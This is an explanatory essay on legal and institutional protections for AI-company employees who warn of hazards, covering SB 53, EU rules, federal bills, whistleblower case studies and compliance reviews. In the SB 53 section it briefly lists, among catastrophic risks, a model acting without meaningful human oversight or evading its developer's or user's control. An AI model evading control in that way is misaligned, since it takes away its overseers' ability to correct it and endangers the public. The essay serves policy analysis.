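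In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk, and the company backed down after press coverage.

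They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff contact the board, regulators and independent experts anonymously, and to tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed. Analysts for the California Assembly quoted the letter while considering SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed that September.

Companies have since met some of these demands. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework for "speak-up culture". Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI got 75%. Anthropic promised anonymity, protection from retaliation, and no contracts discouraging people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI got 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation in its framework.

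The scores measure written promises, so a company with a low score may still treat its staff well. The promises also cover only certain kinds of reports. Anthropic's channel was for reports that the company was breaking its own policy, and G42's was for security incidents and compliance problems, so neither covers an employee who foresees a hazard. She also can't count on anyone else to look for it. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on committing to search for unknown risks, and the rest scored at most 10%.

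### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) is the main American law on the subject. It gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this could include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

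A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

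- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

She can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, her boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't explicitly protect her if she tells a journalist, even when the danger is imminent.

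All employees, covered or not, are protected when they report a violation of the law to the government or to someone senior. This protection matters more now that SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An employee who knows her company skipped a promised test can report that without proving the model is dangerous.

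Developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. This is a particular problem with foresight findings, because colleagues may recognise an argument that only one person has been making.

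If the company retaliates against an employee for her report, she can sue. Once she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof helps in disputes over why someone was fired, which are otherwise very hard to settle. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. State fines are a weaker deterrent because the maximum for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

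*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. It is too early to say how the law works in practice. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

### Europe and Washington

The whistleblower provisions in the EU's AI Act build on the older Whistleblower Directive, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Since August 2026, the directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation against their relatives who work in the same field. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have not acted in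 time. The European Commission's AI Office takes anonymous reports, and the Commission can demand information from developers and fine them.

The directive protects reports of breaches, including likely future ones, but not reports of danger that involve no breach. However, developers of the most powerful models have a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so refusing to look at a serious hazard may be a breach. Each member state applies the directive through its own law. An employee in Dublin could rely on it, but one in San Francisco probably couldn't.

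The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues think this standard is better than California's because it sets no minimum number of victims. The amendment's prospects depend partly on the defence bill, and by mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

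Congress could also weaken the protection Californians already have, because federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would do the same. Either could remove SB 53's whistleblower rules, depending on its final wording.

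The Senate draft could also help people who raise warnings. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that negotiators want companies to demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions. Under such a rule, ignoring a well-argued warning might be illegal. A federal official with the power to block a model could also act on such a warning.

### A foresight finding and no broken rule

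Suppose an employee has worked out that her company's next model could manipulate voters on a large scale. The company has broken no rule, and nothing has gone wrong yet. A colleague has an equally well-argued finding that the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Law | Manipulation of voters | Biological weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Not protected, because it is not one of the three listed kinds of harm | Protected, if she is a covered employee and the danger is specific and substantial |
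| EU rules | Protected only if she reasonably believes the company is breaching its duties, or soon will | The same |
| Federal proposals (not yet law) | Perhaps, as a danger to national security | Probably |

New York already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even to one person. That would probably cover the colleague if she worked there, but election manipulation is harder to describe as a danger to health or safety.

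SB 53 can protect an employee who reports a finding about a future risk, but only for certain hazards. Even an employee who reports one of those hazards can't be sure she is protected. The law doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so she may not know whether a 5% chance is enough. The "specific" standard is also hard to meet when the finding is about a model that doesn't exist yet. She needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the retaliation section if her employer punished her.

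In Europe, the first employee has a better argument than in California. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. If executives refused to consider her finding, she could say they had failed to assess a risk they had named, but she would have little to report if they assessed the risk and disagreed with her.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Legal protection is only part of what an employee has to consider. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at what happened to people who reported wrongdoing in other industries. Beri and Baker randomly picked 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker used news reports, interviews and academic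 work to fill in 58 facts about each case. Where a fact was missing for some cases, they gave a range.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and 43% to 57% had their careers harmed. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though at least a third also had a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them were later exposed.

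An employee can't estimate her own chance of retaliation from these numbers, because the lists contain famous whistleblowers, and being fired probably helps to make a whistleblower famous. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on the lists. With only 30 cases, chance could move the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only successful reports, so they can't show what distinguishes a report that works from one that fails. The finding about moving from internal to external reporting is somewhat more reliable, because an earlier study that did not focus on famous cases found the same pattern.

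The study is also mostly about warnings of existing wrongdoing, which was still going on in 80% of the cases. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew its general nature and extent. They could point to a fraud or a safety violation. Someone warning of a future problem has only an argument, so she may find it harder to get a hearing than they did.

### Reviews by outsiders

An employee who doesn't want to blow the whistle might still answer a question from an outside reviewer. In a *third-party compliance review*, an independent organisation checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe how an accounting firm experienced in compliance could team up with an organisation that understands AI models, such as METR. These reviewers would turn the framework into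 a list of specific controls, then look for evidence of each one in internal reports, technical systems and staff interviews. The company would get the detailed findings, and the public might get a summary. If the reviewers found a serious failure, the company could delay certain releases until it had fixed the problem.

Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but lawmakers dropped the requirement from the final law.

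Staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. But Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to censor themselves. These employees may fear retaliation or think nothing will change. They may worry that talking to an outsider breaches a confidentiality agreement, or that admitting the company knew of a danger will expose it to lawsuits. If a bad review would lower the value of everyone's shares, employees may quietly agree to say little. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what staff are free to discuss would all help.

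A reviewing firm that wants to keep a large client may be lenient. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

A compliance review would do little for an employee who warns of a new hazard, because a company can follow its framework perfectly and still overlook that hazard. Anthropic explicitly limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Reviewers could help if the framework required managers to answer every serious warning in writing, because they could then check whether the employee had received an answer.

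### Objections to going outside

Companies worry that outside reporting will leak secrets. An employee's evidence might include an unreleased model's weaknesses, or enough detail about a biological hazard to help someone exploit it. Reviewers are also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

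The usual reply is to restrict who receives the details. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can share sensitive information at little risk with a government that has good security, and that people can discuss a hazard in general terms without revealing a specific weakness. SB 53 follows this approach by protecting reports to officials but not to the press. Reviewers can read documents in a secure room, with a record of every file they open. These measures work well for regulators and reviewers, but not for public disclosure, because a dangerous detail can't be retracted once it is published. A regulator whom employees trust is probably the best safeguard, because fewer of them would then feel they have to go public.

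Another objection is that protecting and rewarding whistleblowers encourages alarmism. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 staff sort these tips, which would be at least 500 each. Beri and Baker, who want similar rewards for AI, reply that false tips do little harm if the office rarely acts on them. That is true for the companies accused, but a large number of weak tips can still cause staff to miss a good one, and false alarms may make officials less responsive to later warnings.

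However, a share of a fine gives nobody a reason to invent a foresight finding, because there is no fine unless a company has broken a rule. An employee might exaggerate a future danger for attention, but Beri and Baker found clear signs of a wish for fame or status in only one of their 30 cases. Someone who knowingly makes up a danger is also unprotected, because protection requires reasonable cause.

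The most serious objection is that managers may tell safety staff less if they think the information could reach a regulator. Suppose safety staff learn of 90% of hazards and the company deals with half of those, or 45% of the total. An outside channel then pressures executives into dealing with 70% of the hazards that staff know about. If managers become more secretive and staff learn of only 70% of hazards, the company still deals with slightly more of the total than before, 49%. If staff learn of only 60%, the company deals with less, 42%. In this example, the channel helps as long as staff learn of more than about 64% of hazards.

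Nobody has measured this effect at an AI company. A company can limit it by giving safety staff direct access to test results and plans, so they don't depend on what managers choose to tell them. A large developer that commits to this access in its framework and then withholds the information will be breaking SB 53, and any employee can report it. A good internal channel also gives staff less reason to report outside the company, although half of the whistleblowers in the study reported outside first.

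### A hearing without a response

Even a reporting channel that works perfectly may change nothing. SB 53 requires a large company to tell directors about a report and to keep the employee informed, but not to do what she asks. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they do. A regulator could fully agree with the colleague's finding about biological weapons and still have no obvious way to stop the model.

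Directors can act, but they may share the executives' beliefs and incentives. Before the October 2023 attack, Israel's Devil's Advocate unit could write directly to top officials, but nobody seems to have acted on its warning. If directors think a rival will release the same model anyway, hearing about the hazard from an employee won't change that belief. An anonymous report also loses whatever trust its author has earned, which is a disadvantage if persuasion depends on who is speaking.

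Forcing directors to act on a warning would often be wrong, since some warnings are mistaken and others don't justify the action they call for. But a hearing can still affect the decision, because a written warning exposes directors to more blame if they don't act, so they need less convincing to do so.

A company could make a hearing more useful by agreeing beforehand what it must produce. For example, a board committee could promise a written answer within 30 days, giving its estimate of the probability of harm, the cost of the measures it considered, and the evidence that would change its mind. The committee could still decline to act, but the employee would know what to test next, and an investigator could later tell whether the directors had weighed her warning.
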